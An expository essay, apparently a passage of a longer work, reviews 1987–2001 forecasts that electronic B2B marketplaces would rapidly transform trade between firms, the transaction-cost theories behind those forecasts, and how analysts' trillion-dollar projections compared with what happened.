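# Forecasts That Electronic Markets Would Rapidly Transform Commerce, and How They Turned Out

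## How firms bought from each other, and what electronic markets were meant to change

Business-to-business (B2B) trade is trade between firms, such as when a carmaker buys mirrors or a hospital buys gloves. An electronic market is a system in which several buyers and several sellers find each other, agree prices or place orders by computer. Between about 1987 and 2001, many economists, computer scientists and market analysts forecast that electronic markets would soon carry much of the world's trade, and they mostly meant B2B trade. Investors put hundreds of millions of dollars into online marketplaces for steel, chemicals, paper and plastics. Most of those marketplaces closed within a few years, while electronic ordering kept growing over older, private links between firms that already knew each other.

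Business-to-business (B2B) trade looked like a huge market. *Entering the 21st Century* (2000), a report by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, repeated a magazine's estimate that B2B trade made up more than 70 per cent of the regular economy. Kinney (2000), in *An Overview of B2B and Purchasing Technology*, explained that it is so large because each firm along a supply chain buys something, adds to it and sells it on, so the steel in a washing machine changes hands several times before a household buys the machine.

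### One purchase, step by step

A factory buys direct goods, which become part of what it sells, and indirect goods, which keep it running. A valve that a pump maker builds into its pumps is a direct good, while one that its maintenance crew uses to repair a leaking pipe is an indirect good. Anyone on the shop floor may need indirect goods, and the orders are many and small. Specialist buyers buy direct goods in fewer, larger orders. Kinney estimated that a carmaker spends two to four times as much on direct goods as on indirect ones.

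The pump maker's purchase begins long before it places an order. Engineers work out what the valve has to do and write a specification. Buyers look for suppliers who can make it, compare them on price, quality and delivery record, and settle a price and terms with one of them, often in a contract that runs for a year or more. The factory then starts ordering. Materials requirements planning (MRP) software calculates from the production schedule how many valves the factory needs and when, and some factories send new orders every hour. When the valves arrive, receiving staff check them against the order. The accounts department matches the supplier's invoice to the delivery and pays, usually on trade credit, which means some time after the goods arrive. If the valves leak or come late, the two firms have a dispute to settle. The CPR Institute for Dispute Resolution told the Federal Trade Commission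 that such disputes are inevitable, and that dealing with them is as much a part of buying as agreeing the price.

The process for buying the maintenance crew's single valve was shorter but still clumsy. One panellist at the Commission's workshop in June 2000 described the steps. An employee rang the purchasing manager, who rang her own supervisor and passed the answer back. The employee then filled out a purchase order by hand and faxed it to the supplier. The supplier worked out the price and returned an invoice, which somebody else had to process. DeSanti (2000), in *The Evolution of Electronic B2B Marketplaces*, quoted a small steel firm's finance chief who used to make 20 phone calls to get one coil of steel.

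Errors in orders also raised firms' costs. A panellist from BuyProduce, an online marketplace, said a large retailer had told him that 40 per cent of its purchase orders contained mistakes. He concluded that the retailer's accounting, receiving and production staff wasted 40 per cent of their time, which doesn't follow, because they did more than correct orders. Another panellist said a paper transaction cost a small or medium-sized firm $100, compared with $10 through an online marketplace. Panellists with marketplaces to promote supplied many such figures. The National Association of Manufacturers reported a smaller saving, of 10 per cent or more, but nobody at the workshop seems to have defended ordering by fax.

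### What EDI had already automated

Large firms had been sending orders by computer for decades. Electronic data interchange (EDI) is the exchange of fixed-format orders and invoices between the computers of firms that already trade with each other. In North America the formats come from the X12 standard, in which a purchase order is document 850. When the pump maker's MRP software called for 500 more valves, it could send an 850 straight to the supplier's system. The order contained the same information as a posted or faxed one, but nobody had to retype it.

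EDI therefore took over the later steps of a purchase (repeat orders, invoices and payment paperwork) but did little for the earlier ones. X12 included a format for requesting a quotation, but a firm had to know whom to ask, and buyers still chose suppliers and negotiated terms in person, by phone and by fax. Each EDI link also joined one buyer to one supplier. Because firms had to set up every connection separately, at first over private computer networks that were expensive to install and run, the savings went mainly to large companies.

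Even so, EDI was widely used. In *Business Exchanges*, a primer that KPMG Consulting published in 2000, Harting cited a US Department of Commerce figure of $3 trillion in economic activity over EDI that year, among 250,000 American companies. Not all of this was fully automated. A workshop participant from the metals trade described hundreds of steel service centres that received EDI orders on a PC, printed them out and keyed them into their own systems by hand.

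### What the exchanges were supposed to add

At the time, "exchange" usually meant an online B2B marketplace open to many buyers and sellers. Founders of exchanges wanted to handle the early steps of a purchase, which EDI did not cover. The pump maker would search a single website for valve makers it had never heard of, compare them, agree on a price and place the order. DeSanti described a small steel supplier who found more than 50 new customers through one such site in February and March 2000, 90% of whom he had not known before.

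Some exchanges also offered services for the later steps of a purchase. *Why did electronic B2B marketplaces fail?* (Luomakoski, 2010) lists shipping, cargo insurance, finance and customs documents among them. Exchanges typically charged a commission of about 1 per cent, falling to 0.25 per cent on large volumes. The potential revenue from these commissions attracted investors. The analyst Steve Butler recalled in E-Commerce Times' *The New Face of B2B E-Commerce* that everyone believed an exchange could enter a $50 billion industry, take 1 per cent of every transaction and collect $500 million a year.

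Exchanges differed in how they set prices. The word "exchange" could also mean, more narrowly, a market that matches bids and offers continuously, as a stock exchange does. The main forms follow, with examples that Harting and Kinney gave at the time.

| Form | How the price comes about | Goods it suited | Example in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | The seller posts a price, sometimes a private one for a particular buyer | Cheap standard supplies that firms buy often | W.W. Grainger |
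| Forward auction | Buyers bid the price up | Surplus stock, used machinery | TradeOut |
| Reverse auction | Sellers bid the price down to win one buyer's order | Parts made to a buyer's design | FreeMarkets |
| Continuous exchange | Software matches buyers' bids with sellers' asking prices as they arrive | Identical goods in constant trade, such as natural gas | Altra Energy |
| Request for quotation | Sellers answer a buyer's specification with offers | Non-standard goods that firms buy rarely | PartMiner |

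Kinney explained that the choice among the two auctions and the continuous exchange depends on the number of buyers and sellers. A carmaker is the only buyer of its own nameplates, so suppliers compete and the price falls. The owner of a particular used machine is its only seller, so buyers compete and the price rises. A continuous exchange needs many buyers and many sellers of exactly the same thing. It also needs liquidity, meaning enough trade that any buyer or seller can expect to find a match at a fair price.

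The reverse auction was the newest of these to most industrial buyers. At FreeMarkets, which Kinney had helped to found, the buyer wrote a request for quotation with blueprints, quantities, delivery dates and terms, so that only the price remained open. The buyer then chose which suppliers could bid. During the auction, suppliers saw their rivals' bids but not their names, and more than 50 bids in an hour was not unusual. When few suppliers took part, each saw only its own rank, which made it harder for them to signal to one another. The buyer did not have to accept the lowest bid and might pay more for better quality or a closer factory. Kinney, who was selling the service, reported average savings of 15 to 17 per cent. He measured them against the last price the buyer had paid, not against what an ordinary renegotiation might have achieved.

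### Spot buying and contract buying

A firm that buys on the spot market makes a one-off purchase when a need arises, at that day's price, as the maintenance crew with the leaking pipe does. A firm that buys on contract settles the supplier, price and terms in advance and then places orders under that agreement, as the pump maker does. Either kind of purchase can use any of the pricing methods in the table, but some methods suit one kind better than the other. Luomakoski describes the typical exchange as a place for spot purchases of the materials that go into products. FreeMarkets mostly auctioned contracts of twelve months or longer.

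Kinney had a commercial reason to prefer long contracts, but the advantages he listed are plausible. A supplier gives a better price for a year's business than for a week's because it can plan its production and spend less on selling. Preparing an auction also costs money, and a firm that runs one a year spreads that cost over many orders. Parts made to order also need tooling and sample tests before the first delivery. The pump maker therefore chooses a supplier and places an order at separate times, perhaps months apart, and often different people handle each step. A consumer on a shopping website does both in a few minutes. Much of the early excitement about B2B came from people who had watched consumer sites succeed and expected firms to buy in the same way.

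### Who owned the marketplace

An independent exchange belonged to outsiders, typically entrepreneurs and venture capitalists who did not buy or sell the goods themselves. Its selling point was neutrality, since a valve maker might hesitate to show its prices on a site that its largest customer owned. A consortium exchange belonged to large firms in the industry, and its backers argued that the owners' purchases would give it liquidity from the first day. Many exchanges fell in between, because independents with too little trade began offering shares to big buyers and sellers. SciQuest, a marketplace for laboratory supplies, issued warrants (rights to buy its shares) to firms that made non-binding commitments to trade $5 million a year on it.

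A private network is an electronic ordering system that one firm runs for trading partners it has chosen. It may use EDI, the web or both. The pump maker can send orders to its valve suppliers quickly and accurately, and no outside supplier can underbid them. Federal Trade Commission staff noted in 2000 that many firms were still considering this option, and that it might save as much as an exchange with less trouble.

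### From the first electronic orders to the closures

The idea of a common trade document is older than computer links between firms. The consultant Roger Clarke traces it to the Berlin Airlift of 1948, when cargo arrived with manifests in different layouts and languages and the organisers devised a standard one. In the early 1960s, according to *History of EDI*, a few large companies had their main suppliers dial in and download orders. Each company used its own format, so a supplier had to write a new program for each customer. The American transport industry started work on shared formats in 1968 and, according to *Electronic Data Interchange*, approved its first document in 1975. The committee behind the X12 standard was formed in 1979. Electronic data interchange (EDI) was well established by 1987, when the electronic markets hypothesis appeared. The hypothesis was that cheaper coordination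 by computer shifts activity from inside firms to markets.

The web exchanges came much faster. FreeMarkets dates from 1995, the year Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, sold shares to the public. From the third quarter of 1998, according to Harting, entrepreneurs were launching about one trading hub a day. On 2 November 1999, General Motors and Ford each announced an online exchange for their own purchasing, and on 25 February 2000 they agreed to merge the two and bring in DaimlerChrysler. The merged exchange, Covisint, would link more than 30,000 suppliers and expected to handle up to $300 billion a year, according to E-Commerce Times' *U.S. Bullish on B2B*.

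Much of this was still only planned. DeSanti's June 2000 count of about 600 marketplaces included those that had only been announced. Covisint was not yet operating that September and had no rules for who could take part. A survey of American manufacturers in spring 2000 found that 80 per cent had websites but only 1 per cent were doing business through them.

Butler estimated that there were more than 2,000 exchanges at the peak. Closures began in 2000, and by the end of 2003, according to Luomakoski, many of the ventures had shut, shrunk drastically or changed their business. By the time Butler spoke to the E-Commerce Times, nine in ten of the surviving B2B companies had shifted their focus from trading or matching buyers with sellers to helping big buyers exchange paperwork with their smaller suppliers. This was roughly what EDI had done, but at a lower cost.

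### Three claims in one forecast

At the height of the boom, forecasters tended to predict together that trade between firms would become electronic, that it would go through open markets where buyers could deal with sellers they had not known before, and that all this would happen within about five years. None of these three claims implies the others, because firms could send every order by computer and still buy from the same suppliers, or move to open markets over thirty years instead of five.

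The Commission's staff conflated trade through B2B marketplaces with all online trade between firms. They wrote that some people expected marketplace trade to reach trillions of dollars within five years, but most of the forecasts in their footnote were for all online purchases between firms, with or without a marketplace. They added that the reliability of such predictions was hard to gauge. Harting gave a shorter timeframe, writing in his summary that B2B marketplaces will become an integral part of buying and selling within three years, for companies of all sizes and in every major world market, although in the body of his text he wrote "could" instead of "will".

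The first claim also depends on what counts as electronic. The Commission's staff used "e-commerce" only for trade over the internet, but acknowledged a broader definition that included EDI and even the telephone. If EDI is included, the Commerce Department's $3 trillion figure would mean that American firms were already trading with each other electronically on a large scale before most of the exchanges opened.

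After the exchanges faltered, analysts kept the first and third claims but gave up most of the second. According to SupplyChainBrain's *Public e marketplaces lose momentum so vendors focus on private networks*, the research firm Gartner trimmed its near-term forecasts but still expected $8.5 trillion of internet trade between firms by 2005. But analysts now thought that perhaps as much as 85 per cent of this trade would go through private marketplaces that companies set up with their key customers and suppliers.

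## The theory that cheaper coordination would favour markets and remove middlemen

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets can direct economic activity without managers. He answered that using a market costs money. These transaction costs, as economists call them, are the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms, and checking and enforcing the deal. Where they are high, a firm does the work itself. *Blockchain Technology as Economic Infrastructure*, a 2019 paper from RMIT University in Melbourne, recounts how Oliver Williamson later turned this into a theory of when a firm should make a component and when it should buy one. Computers looked likely to cut transaction costs, and so to change what firms made and what they bought.

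### Production costs against coordination costs

In *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (1986), Malone, Yates and Benjamin applied this reasoning to computers. The paper was a conference summary of their June 1987 article, which is the source of the electronic markets hypothesis.

Malone and colleagues began with two ways of organising the flow of goods from one stage of production to the next. In a market, the buyer chooses among many potential sellers. In a hierarchy, managers direct the flow and the buyer has only one supplier, which may be a department of the same firm or a separate firm. By their definition, a pump maker that gets all its valves over an EDI link from one independent valve maker is in a hierarchy.

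Each arrangement has production costs, for making and distributing the goods, and coordination costs, for processing the information needed to settle the design, price, quantity and delivery date. Markets have lower production costs because a valve maker with forty customers keeps its machines busier than a workshop that serves one pump factory. They have higher coordination costs because the buyer has to gather information about suppliers and guard against being exploited by them.

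Two features of a product raise these market coordination costs. One is asset specificity, the degree to which a product suits only one buyer. If a valve fits only one company's pumps, the supplier needs tooling that is useless for other customers and the buyer cannot easily go elsewhere, so each can press the other for better terms. The other feature is complexity of description. A buyer can specify a tonne of standard steel in a line or two, but specifying a control system takes drawings, test results and long discussions.

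Computers make coordination cheaper inside firms as well as between them. Malone and colleagues argued that this still favours markets, because markets are at a disadvantage in coordination, and that disadvantage matters less as coordination gets cheaper. Some invented numbers for the pump maker illustrate this. Many firms use its standard valve, but its special valve fits only its own pumps.

| Cost per valve | Standard: make | Standard: buy | Special: make | Special: buy |
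|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | $100 | $85 | $100 | $97 |
| Coordination, before computers | $10 | $30 | $10 | $40 |
| Total before | $110 | $115 | $110 | $137 |
| Coordination, after costs halve | $5 | $15 | $5 | $20 |
| Total after | $105 | $100 | $105 | $117 |

Before computers, the pump maker makes both the standard valve and the special valve. Halving coordination costs saves $5 on each valve it makes and $15 on each standard valve it buys, so buying the standard valve becomes cheaper than making it. The pump maker still makes the special valve. An outside supplier could not sell that valve to anyone else, so its production costs would be only slightly lower than the pump maker's, and the contract would need more care.

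More generally, buying is cheaper when the saving on production exceeds the remaining gap in coordination costs. If *k* is the fraction of the old coordination costs that remains, the pump maker buys the standard valve when 15 > 20*k*, so coordination costs must fall by more than a quarter. It buys the special valve when 3 > 30*k*, so they must fall by more than nine-tenths. Malone and colleagues expected technology to narrow these gaps too, with flexible machinery making it cheaper to customise goods for one buyer and electronic links making it cheaper to send complicated descriptions.

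The table's result depends on the assumption that computers cut every coordination cost by the same proportion. Suppose instead that new planning software cuts the cost of managing the firm's own workshop from $10 to $2, but the cost of dealing with outsiders falls only from $30 to $25. Making the standard valve now costs $102 and buying it costs $110, so the pump maker has more reason than before to keep its workshop. Coase had expected something like this. Weber and van Heck (2007), in *Electronic Markets*, quoted his view that the telephone and telegraph would tend to make firms larger because they made it cheaper to run an organisation over long distances.

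Historical evidence supported both views. In *The Telegraph's Effect on Nineteenth Century Markets and Firms*, Yates described an American economy of small firms in local markets. As communication and transport improved, some industries developed fast national markets, while in others small firms merged into large ones that ran several stages of production themselves. Malone and colleagues had reasons for expecting computers to favour markets overall, but the telegraph was not a clear precedent for this.

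### From an airline's own system to an open market

Malone and colleagues also described how electronic markets would develop, using airline tickets as their model. United Airlines gave travel agents a reservation system that could book only United flights. American Airlines responded with one that listed every airline's flights but put American's first, and United soon did the same with its own. Eventually other airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board, the industry's regulator, forced both to drop the biased order.

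They thought many other industries would repeat this pattern. A seller would set up an electronic channel for its own products, and competition and the law would turn it into an unbiased market. Software would then sort the offers to suit each buyer, perhaps acting as an automated agent. American Hospital Supply, for example, took customers' orders over electronic links. Because most of its products were standard and easy to describe, they predicted that its system, or a competitor's, would eventually include many suppliers' goods.

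As evidence of a shift to markets, Malone and colleagues reported that travel agents' share of airline bookings had doubled from 35 to 70 per cent, while the share made through the airlines' own sales departments had fallen. Passengers had more airlines to choose from, but they chose through a middleman. The airline figures therefore support the prediction of a move to markets, but not the separate prediction that middlemen would disappear.

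### The argument over middlemen

Disintermediation is the removal of middlemen between producer and buyer. Benjamin and Wigand (1995), in *Electronic Markets and Virtual Value Chains on the Information Superhighway*, estimated how much it might save a shirt buyer. In their example, a shirt costs $52.72 when it passes through a wholesaler and a retailer, $41.34 without the wholesaler, and $20.45 when the manufacturer sells it directly. They put the saving from dropping the wholesaler at about 28 per cent, but $11.38 is only 22 per cent of the original price. Dropping both middlemen saves 61 per cent. They expected changes of this kind once a high-speed network reached people's homes, "most likely over a ten-year period".

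The shopper gets these savings only if most of the middlemen's work disappears along with their charges. Benjamin and Wigand rightly argued that when the network bypasses a middleman, it also removes a stage of transport and storage, but somebody still has to keep the shirts in stock, send them out one at a time and deal with the ones that don't fit.

Benjamin and Wigand's evidence from finance also pointed to a new kind of middleman. The broker Charles Schwab ran an electronic market called OneSource, where investors could choose among mutual funds. A typical fund charged 0.5 per cent a year on the money it managed and paid half of that to Schwab to be listed. Investors held $10 billion through OneSource, so Schwab collected about $25 million a year. Benjamin and Wigand called this the "market maker effect", in which consumers do well, producers lose their margins, and whoever runs the market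 keeps the remaining profit. They thought software that searched many sellers directly might one day take away the market maker's profit too.

Popular writers went further. In *The Digital Economy* (1996), Don Tapscott warned that digital networks were eliminating middlemen. According to the book chapter *Intermediaries*, his list of those in danger included wholesalers, travel agents, cinemas and government bureaucrats.

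Sarkar, Butler and Steinfield (1995), in *Intermediaries and Cybermediaries*, thought networks were more likely to strengthen middlemen than to remove them, and developed the case in *Cybermediaries in Electronic Marketspace* (1998). They pointed out that a network which makes it cheaper for manufacturers and shoppers to deal with each other also makes it cheaper for both to deal with a shop. Suppose the transaction costs are $12 for a direct sale and $9 for a sale through a shop, with $4 between manufacturer and shop and $5 between shop and customer. If the network halves all these costs, the totals fall to $6 and $4.50. The direct sale becomes cheaper only if its transaction costs fall by a larger proportion than those of the sale through the shop.

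Sarkar and colleagues also used the make-or-buy argument against the forecast. A manufacturer can handle its own distribution or pay a specialist to do it. The specialist can usually do it more cheaply because it spreads its costs over many producers' goods. The manufacturer's main reason for not using one is the trouble of coordinating with an outsider, so cheaper coordination gives it more reason to hire the specialist. They called the new online middlemen "cybermediaries" and predicted that a typical online purchase would involve more firms than a traditional one, even if the goods passed through fewer hands. One firm might help the shopper find a product, another evaluate it and a third settle the payment, while Federal Express delivered the parcel.

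Early evidence went against the prediction that middlemen would disappear. *An Exploratory Study of the Emerging Role of Electronic Intermediaries* (Bailey and Bakos) examined thirteen firms in electronic commerce and concluded that markets adopting information technology do not necessarily lose their middlemen. Thirteen case studies cannot show how common each outcome was, but they are enough to refute the idea that middlemen must go. *Strategies for Internet Middlemen in the Intermediation/Disintermediation/Reintermediation Cycle* (Chircu and Kauffman) used short cases from several industries to describe a cycle in which middlemen lose their place and later regain it.

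The travel business, where the theory had started, ended up with both direct sales and middlemen. Rensmann and Klein (2011), in *Sarkar, Butler & Steinfield (1995) "Intermediaries and Cybermediaries" Revisited*, found airlines such as Ryanair and easyJet selling only through their own websites, alongside large online agents such as Expedia and Travelocity. A traveller who wants a cheap seat from Frankfurt to London can easily check a few airlines, but an online agent saves more effort for someone who also wants a small hotel and a car and would otherwise have to deal with three suppliers.

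Rensmann and Klein complained that the 1995 model by Sarkar and colleagues allowed for four outcomes without explaining when to expect each. Direct selling could persist or replace middlemen, old middlemen could grow stronger, and new ones could appear where producers had sold directly. The complaint is fair, since almost any result would fit the model. But Sarkar and colleagues had set out to show that cheaper communication would not necessarily eliminate middlemen, and for that they needed only to show that other outcomes were possible.

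### More buying, from fewer suppliers

The argument over middlemen was mostly about consumers. For trade between firms, Clemons, Reddi and Row (1993) challenged the electronic markets hypothesis more directly in *The Impact of Information Technology on the Organization of Economic Activity*. They agreed that firms would make less and buy more, but expected them to buy from fewer suppliers, in long and stable relationships. They called this the "move to the middle".

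They argue that working closely with a supplier was riskier before computers. A firm might build a plant next door or train staff for that one relationship, and it lost most of what it had spent if the relationship broke down. Many firms bought the supplier instead, or put up with poor coordination. Spending on information technology is safer because a firm can use much of the same equipment with another supplier, and computers also make it easier to monitor what a supplier is doing. So a firm can coordinate closely with an outside supplier without owning it, and benefit from the supplier's larger scale.

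Clemons and colleagues thought economies of scale and learning would then keep the number of suppliers down. If linking a supplier's computers to the pump maker's and teaching both staffs to work together costs $50,000, that is $5 an order over 10,000 orders. Splitting the same orders among ten suppliers, at $50,000 each, raises the cost to $50 an order. Using ten suppliers would save money only if it lowered the average price by more than $45 an order.

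To tell which theory is right, a researcher therefore has to count suppliers as well as measure outsourcing. A pump maker that closes its workshop and buys all its valves from one outside firm is doing what Clemons and colleagues predicted, but Malone and colleagues would say it has moved from one hierarchy to another.

The cases that Benjamin and Wigand described in 1995 fit the move to the middle better. Benjamin had helped propose the original hypothesis, yet he and Wigand acknowledged that, "contrary to prediction", they could find few reports of electronic markets expanding, while electronic links with single suppliers were spreading fast. Xerox had cut its suppliers from several thousand to several hundred as it moved to just-in-time production, and Whirlpool's chief executive wanted fewer suppliers so that the company could work with them on improving its processes. Benjamin and Wigand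 attributed this partly to the need for assured delivery and very high quality, and partly to sellers' fear of losing their margins. Two large manufacturers are too few to generalise from, and both might have cut their supplier lists without any new computers. Still, if falling coordination costs were pushing firms towards open markets, other pressures were stronger at these two.

### Twenty years of evidence

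Glassberg and Merhout (2007), in *Electronic Markets Hypothesis Redux*, found that more than 300 publications had cited the 1987 article but few studies had tested its claims. Many of the publications apparently took the claims as true.

Glassberg and Merhout drew on studies of four consumer industries: home mortgages, residential property, financial services and recorded music. Electronic markets had developed in all four, and computers had made products easier to describe in at least three. House listings, for example, had become standard and searchable. But there was no sign that technology had made the products less specific to one buyer, or that specificity mattered much. Electronic markets had developed for houses and collectibles, where specificity is high, as well as for mortgages and music, where it is low. They also argued that complexity of description is not really a separate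 factor from coordination cost, since complicated products are harder to compare because the comparison takes more coordination.

The consumer results support the hypothesis less than they seem to. Malone and colleagues asked whether buyers would use a market or a hierarchy, which could mean producing something themselves or signing a long-term contract with one supplier. Households rarely do either when they need a mortgage or want to buy records. As Glassberg and Merhout recognised, consumers were mostly choosing between an electronic market and an ordinary one. Growth in online shopping therefore shows that computers improved existing markets, but not that they moved activity out of firms.

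For trade between firms, where that claim could be true, Glassberg and Merhout found that online markets had grown more slowly than expected. They blamed the theory's narrow focus on cost. Industrial buyers also care about flexibility, timing and quality that contracts cannot fully specify, and a buyer whose supplier performs well has little reason to look for another. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure how much each factor mattered.

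An information systems conference in Montreal in December 2007 scheduled a debate on the theory's first twenty years. Malone and Yannis Bakos, an economist of electronic markets, were to discuss the theory itself. Benjamin was to argue that the data supported it, and Wigand, his 1995 co-author, that they did not. The session's chairs, Weber and van Heck, called the evidence "mixed" in their announcement. They counted eBay, Nasdaq, online freelance marketplaces and the outsourcing of business processes in the theory's favour. Their evidence against it was failed ventures such as the carmakers' Covisint and greater vertical integration at many firms, which had brought more stages of production under one owner. They also noted that many buyers and vendors now worked in tight partnerships that looked nothing like a spot market. These examples do not show whether the share of activity going through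 markets rose or fell.

Later writers have reached opposite verdicts on the thesis. The Economist's *Why collaborative thinking beats individual smarts* said that evidence confirming it "is now everywhere". The RMIT paper concluded that the predicted change in firms "did not come to pass", because technology had done too little to stop trading partners cheating one another. That paper proposed blockchain as the remedy, which gave it a reason to emphasise the problem. But both verdicts are possible because nobody had agreed on what to count. Amazon, for example, runs a marketplace for other sellers and is also an enormous hierarchy. Alt and Klein (2011), in *Twenty Years of Electronic Markets Research*, noted that the term "electronic markets" covers both online B2B markets for spot purchases and those for long-term contracts. Even an accurate count of marketplaces would therefore not show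 which way firms were buying.

### Would everyone pay the same low price?

If shoppers can compare every seller at no cost, sellers of identical goods should charge much the same price, close to what the goods cost to supply. Economists would call this a fall in price dispersion. Benjamin and Wigand relied for this on Bakos, who had shown that even a small cost of searching can keep prices well above the cost of production. Suppose every shop charges $20 for a book, and checking another shop costs a customer $1 in time and bus fare. A shop can raise its price to $20.90 without losing the customer at its counter. The other shops can do the same, and then the first can raise its price again. If a website lists every shop's price, a shop that raises its price would lose customers to the others.

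Sellers found ways to make prices harder to compare. Alt and Klein accepted that comparison sites had made markets much more transparent, but wrote that companies had avoided all-out price wars by creating new gaps in what buyers know. Low-cost airlines simplified their flights to suit online sales, and airlines then offered checked luggage and extra legroom separately. Two flights with the same advertised fare can therefore cost a passenger quite different amounts. Easy search makes prices converge only if buyers can see the whole price, which sellers partly control.

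### A direction without a date

Malone and colleagues were right that electronic markets would become common for things that are easy to describe, and that software would tailor offers to individual buyers. They were too confident that competition and regulation would remove bias. Weber and van Heck judged in 2007 that few online markets were free of bias and that single-supplier marketplaces had survived. Malone and colleagues' central prediction, a general shift from hierarchies to markets, has the weakest support in trade between firms. Clemons and colleagues' account, in which firms work more closely with fewer suppliers, seems to describe that trade better.

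In an interview quoted by Alt and Klein, Malone later said that he and his co-authors had been trying "to predict broad, historical trends". Comparing production and coordination costs suits that purpose, since it indicates which way a firm should move when coordination gets cheaper. It does not show how fast coordination costs will fall, how large the gaps are for each product, or how long a firm takes to change the way it buys. Analysts therefore could not use the theory to put a dollar figure on B2B trade in 2004. Benjamin and Wigand's figure of ten years was a guess about when fast networks would reach people's homes.

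## How analysts arrived at forecasts of trillions of dollars

Research firms such as Forrester, Gartner and Jupiter Communications produced the dollar figures, which could not be derived from Malone and colleagues' theory. These firms sold reports and advice about technology to other companies, and for several years nobody could check their figures against official ones. In *Measuring Electronic Commerce* (1997), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, described such firms as the only source of data on the subject. The Boston Fed, a regional arm of the American central bank, reported in its article *Business to Business on the Internet* (2000) that the US government would not publish its first estimates of online trade between businesses until early 2001.

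### The early forecasts of online shopping were too low

In 1995 Jupiter predicted that consumers would spend $3.1 billion online in 1998, and Forrester predicted $2.3 billion. According to a database of internet predictions at Elon University, they spent more than $13 billion. Forrester's own estimate of 1998 spending was lower, at $7.8 billion (Elstein, *As the Dot-Com Era Fades, Forecasters Face Skepticism*, 2001), but still more than three times its 1995 forecast.

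The two firms were too low again in 1997, when Forrester predicted $7.2 billion of online shopping in 2000 and Jupiter predicted $15.6 billion. *Online sales on the rise* (Richtmyer, 2000) reported that by August 2000 Forrester expected the year's total to reach $38.8 billion and Jupiter expected $28 billion. The Commerce Department later counted $25.8 billion, excluding flights and event tickets, more than three times Forrester's original figure. The more cautious firm eMarketer was also too low. In November 1998 it expected worldwide sales of $14.8 billion in 2000 (Cox, 1998, *Report Forecasts 784% Increase in Online Shopping Revenues*), less than Americans alone went on to spend.

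Forrester's analyst told Richtmyer that nobody in 1997 would have believed computers would cost $500 and internet access would be free. Jupiter's forecasting director said his firm had always tried to be conservative, and attributed an "almost artificial jump" in shopping to huge marketing campaigns by companies like America Online. He warned that the money for such campaigns might run out. Both firms had meanwhile raised their forecasts. In *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004*, Forrester forecast a ninefold rise in online retail sales in five years.

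Forrester's first B2B forecast also looked too low at first. In mid-1997 it predicted that US trade between firms over the internet would reach $327 billion by 2002, and about eighteen months later it said growth had outpaced that projection. The US Commerce Department's *The Emerging Digital Economy II* reported in 1999 that electronic commerce was growing faster than the previous year's most optimistic projections. After several forecasts that seemed too low, analysts had a reasonable basis for predicting higher figures. None is on record as reasoning this way, but their forecasts did rise steeply.

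### The forecasts side by side

| Forecaster and date | Region | Target year | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActivMedia, April 1998 | World | 2002 | $1.23 trillion | All revenue from the web, including consumers |
| Forrester, late 1998 | US | 2003 | $1.3 trillion | Trade between firms over the internet |
| ActivMedia, June 1999 | World | 2003 | $1.3 trillion | All e-commerce revenue |
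| Boston Consulting Group, December 1999 | US | 2003 | $2.8 trillion | B2B, including $780 billion of EDI over private networks |
| Gartner, early 2000 | World | 2004 | $7.29 trillion | B2B, with $2.71 trillion through online marketplaces |
| Forrester, February 2000 | US | 2004 | $2.7 trillion | B2B with the final order placed online, 53% of it through marketplaces |
| eMarketer, 2000 | World | 2003 | $1.255 trillion | B2B, compiled from other firms' figures |
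| Forrester, 2000 | World | 2004 | $6.8 trillion | B2B and consumer sales |
| Boston Consulting Group, 2000 | US | 2004 | $4.8 trillion | B2B, including EDI |
| Jupiter, 2000 | US | 2005 | $6.3 trillion | B2B trade in goods, without services |
| Goldman Sachs, 2000 | World | 2005 | $4.5 trillion | B2B |
| Gartner, 2001 | World | 2005 | $8.5 trillion | B2B orders over the internet, without private EDI networks |

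These forecasts cannot all be right, even allowing for their different definitions. *Business-to-Business Electronic Commerce* (Lucking-Reiley and Spulber, 2000) quoted two forecasts for 2005, in which Jupiter expected more online trade in American goods than Goldman Sachs expected worldwide.

Most of the forecasts assumed very rapid growth. Gartner started from $145 billion in 1999, according to the trade publication Datamation, so its forecast required trade to grow fiftyfold in five years, or more than double every year. Forrester's 1998 forecast started from $43 billion and required trade to almost double every year.

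Forecasters changed these growth curves surprisingly little when revenue fell short. ActivMedia had projected web revenue of $73.9 billion for 1998 and $180 billion for 1999 (Nicholls, 1998, *E-Commerce Revenues to Top $1.2 Trillion By 2002*). By June 1999 it had cut the 1999 figure to $95 billion (Cox, 1999, *Report Projects 1999 E-Commerce Revenues at $95 Billion*). Its figures imply that revenue grew by 72 per cent in 1998, while ActivMedia had expected about 240 per cent. It nevertheless forecast that growth would rise to 150 per cent, and it delayed the date when revenue would first reach $1 trillion by only a year.

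Gartner's 2001 revision was similar. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported on its news site that Gartner took its figures for total trade from the forecasting company WEFA, which had just cut its projection for 2005 by 16 per cent because of the economic downturn. Gartner made a smaller cut, arguing that the downturn would push firms towards money-saving tools such as online marketplaces. It also expected the downturn to slow the move from private EDI networks to the internet. Its forecast for 2004 fell to $6 trillion, which was still fourteen times its estimate for 2000.

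### Inside Forrester's model

Forrester's forecast is the easiest to examine because its announcement, *eMarketplaces Will Lead US Business eCommerce To $2.7 Trillion In 2004*, described its data and methods. Analysts modelled trade in 13 supply chains for physical goods, using government data, industry sources and their own research. They interviewed 80 purchasing, sales and marketing executives, or about six per supply chain. All worked at Fortune 1,000 firms, the largest companies in America, so the interviews included no small suppliers.

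The model then applied a growth curve to online trade. *Forrester*, a trade-press report in Redmond Channel Partner on the model's 1998 version, described a "commerce threshold" of 18 to 24 months in which an industry prepares to trade online, followed by five to ten years of "hypergrowth". Leading firms would bring in their suppliers and customers, who would bring in theirs. In *North America Will Lead Global eCommerce To $6.8 Trillion In 2004*, Forrester later dated hypergrowth for whole regions, saying that the US had reached it in 2000 and Eastern Europe would follow in 2005. Its research director said online trade would keep rising "regardless of the fate of any particular country, sector, or company".

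Forrester did not publish the equations, but a later European report, *The Future Of Europe's Online B2B Trade* (2002), gives a better idea of how such a curve works. In it, Metcalfe, Meringer and Méndez estimated each industry's saturation level (the share of its trade that would ever go online) from traits such as how complex and perishable its products were. They estimated the speed of adoption separately, from traits such as executives' commitment and spending on computers. The result is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, and flattens near the saturation level.

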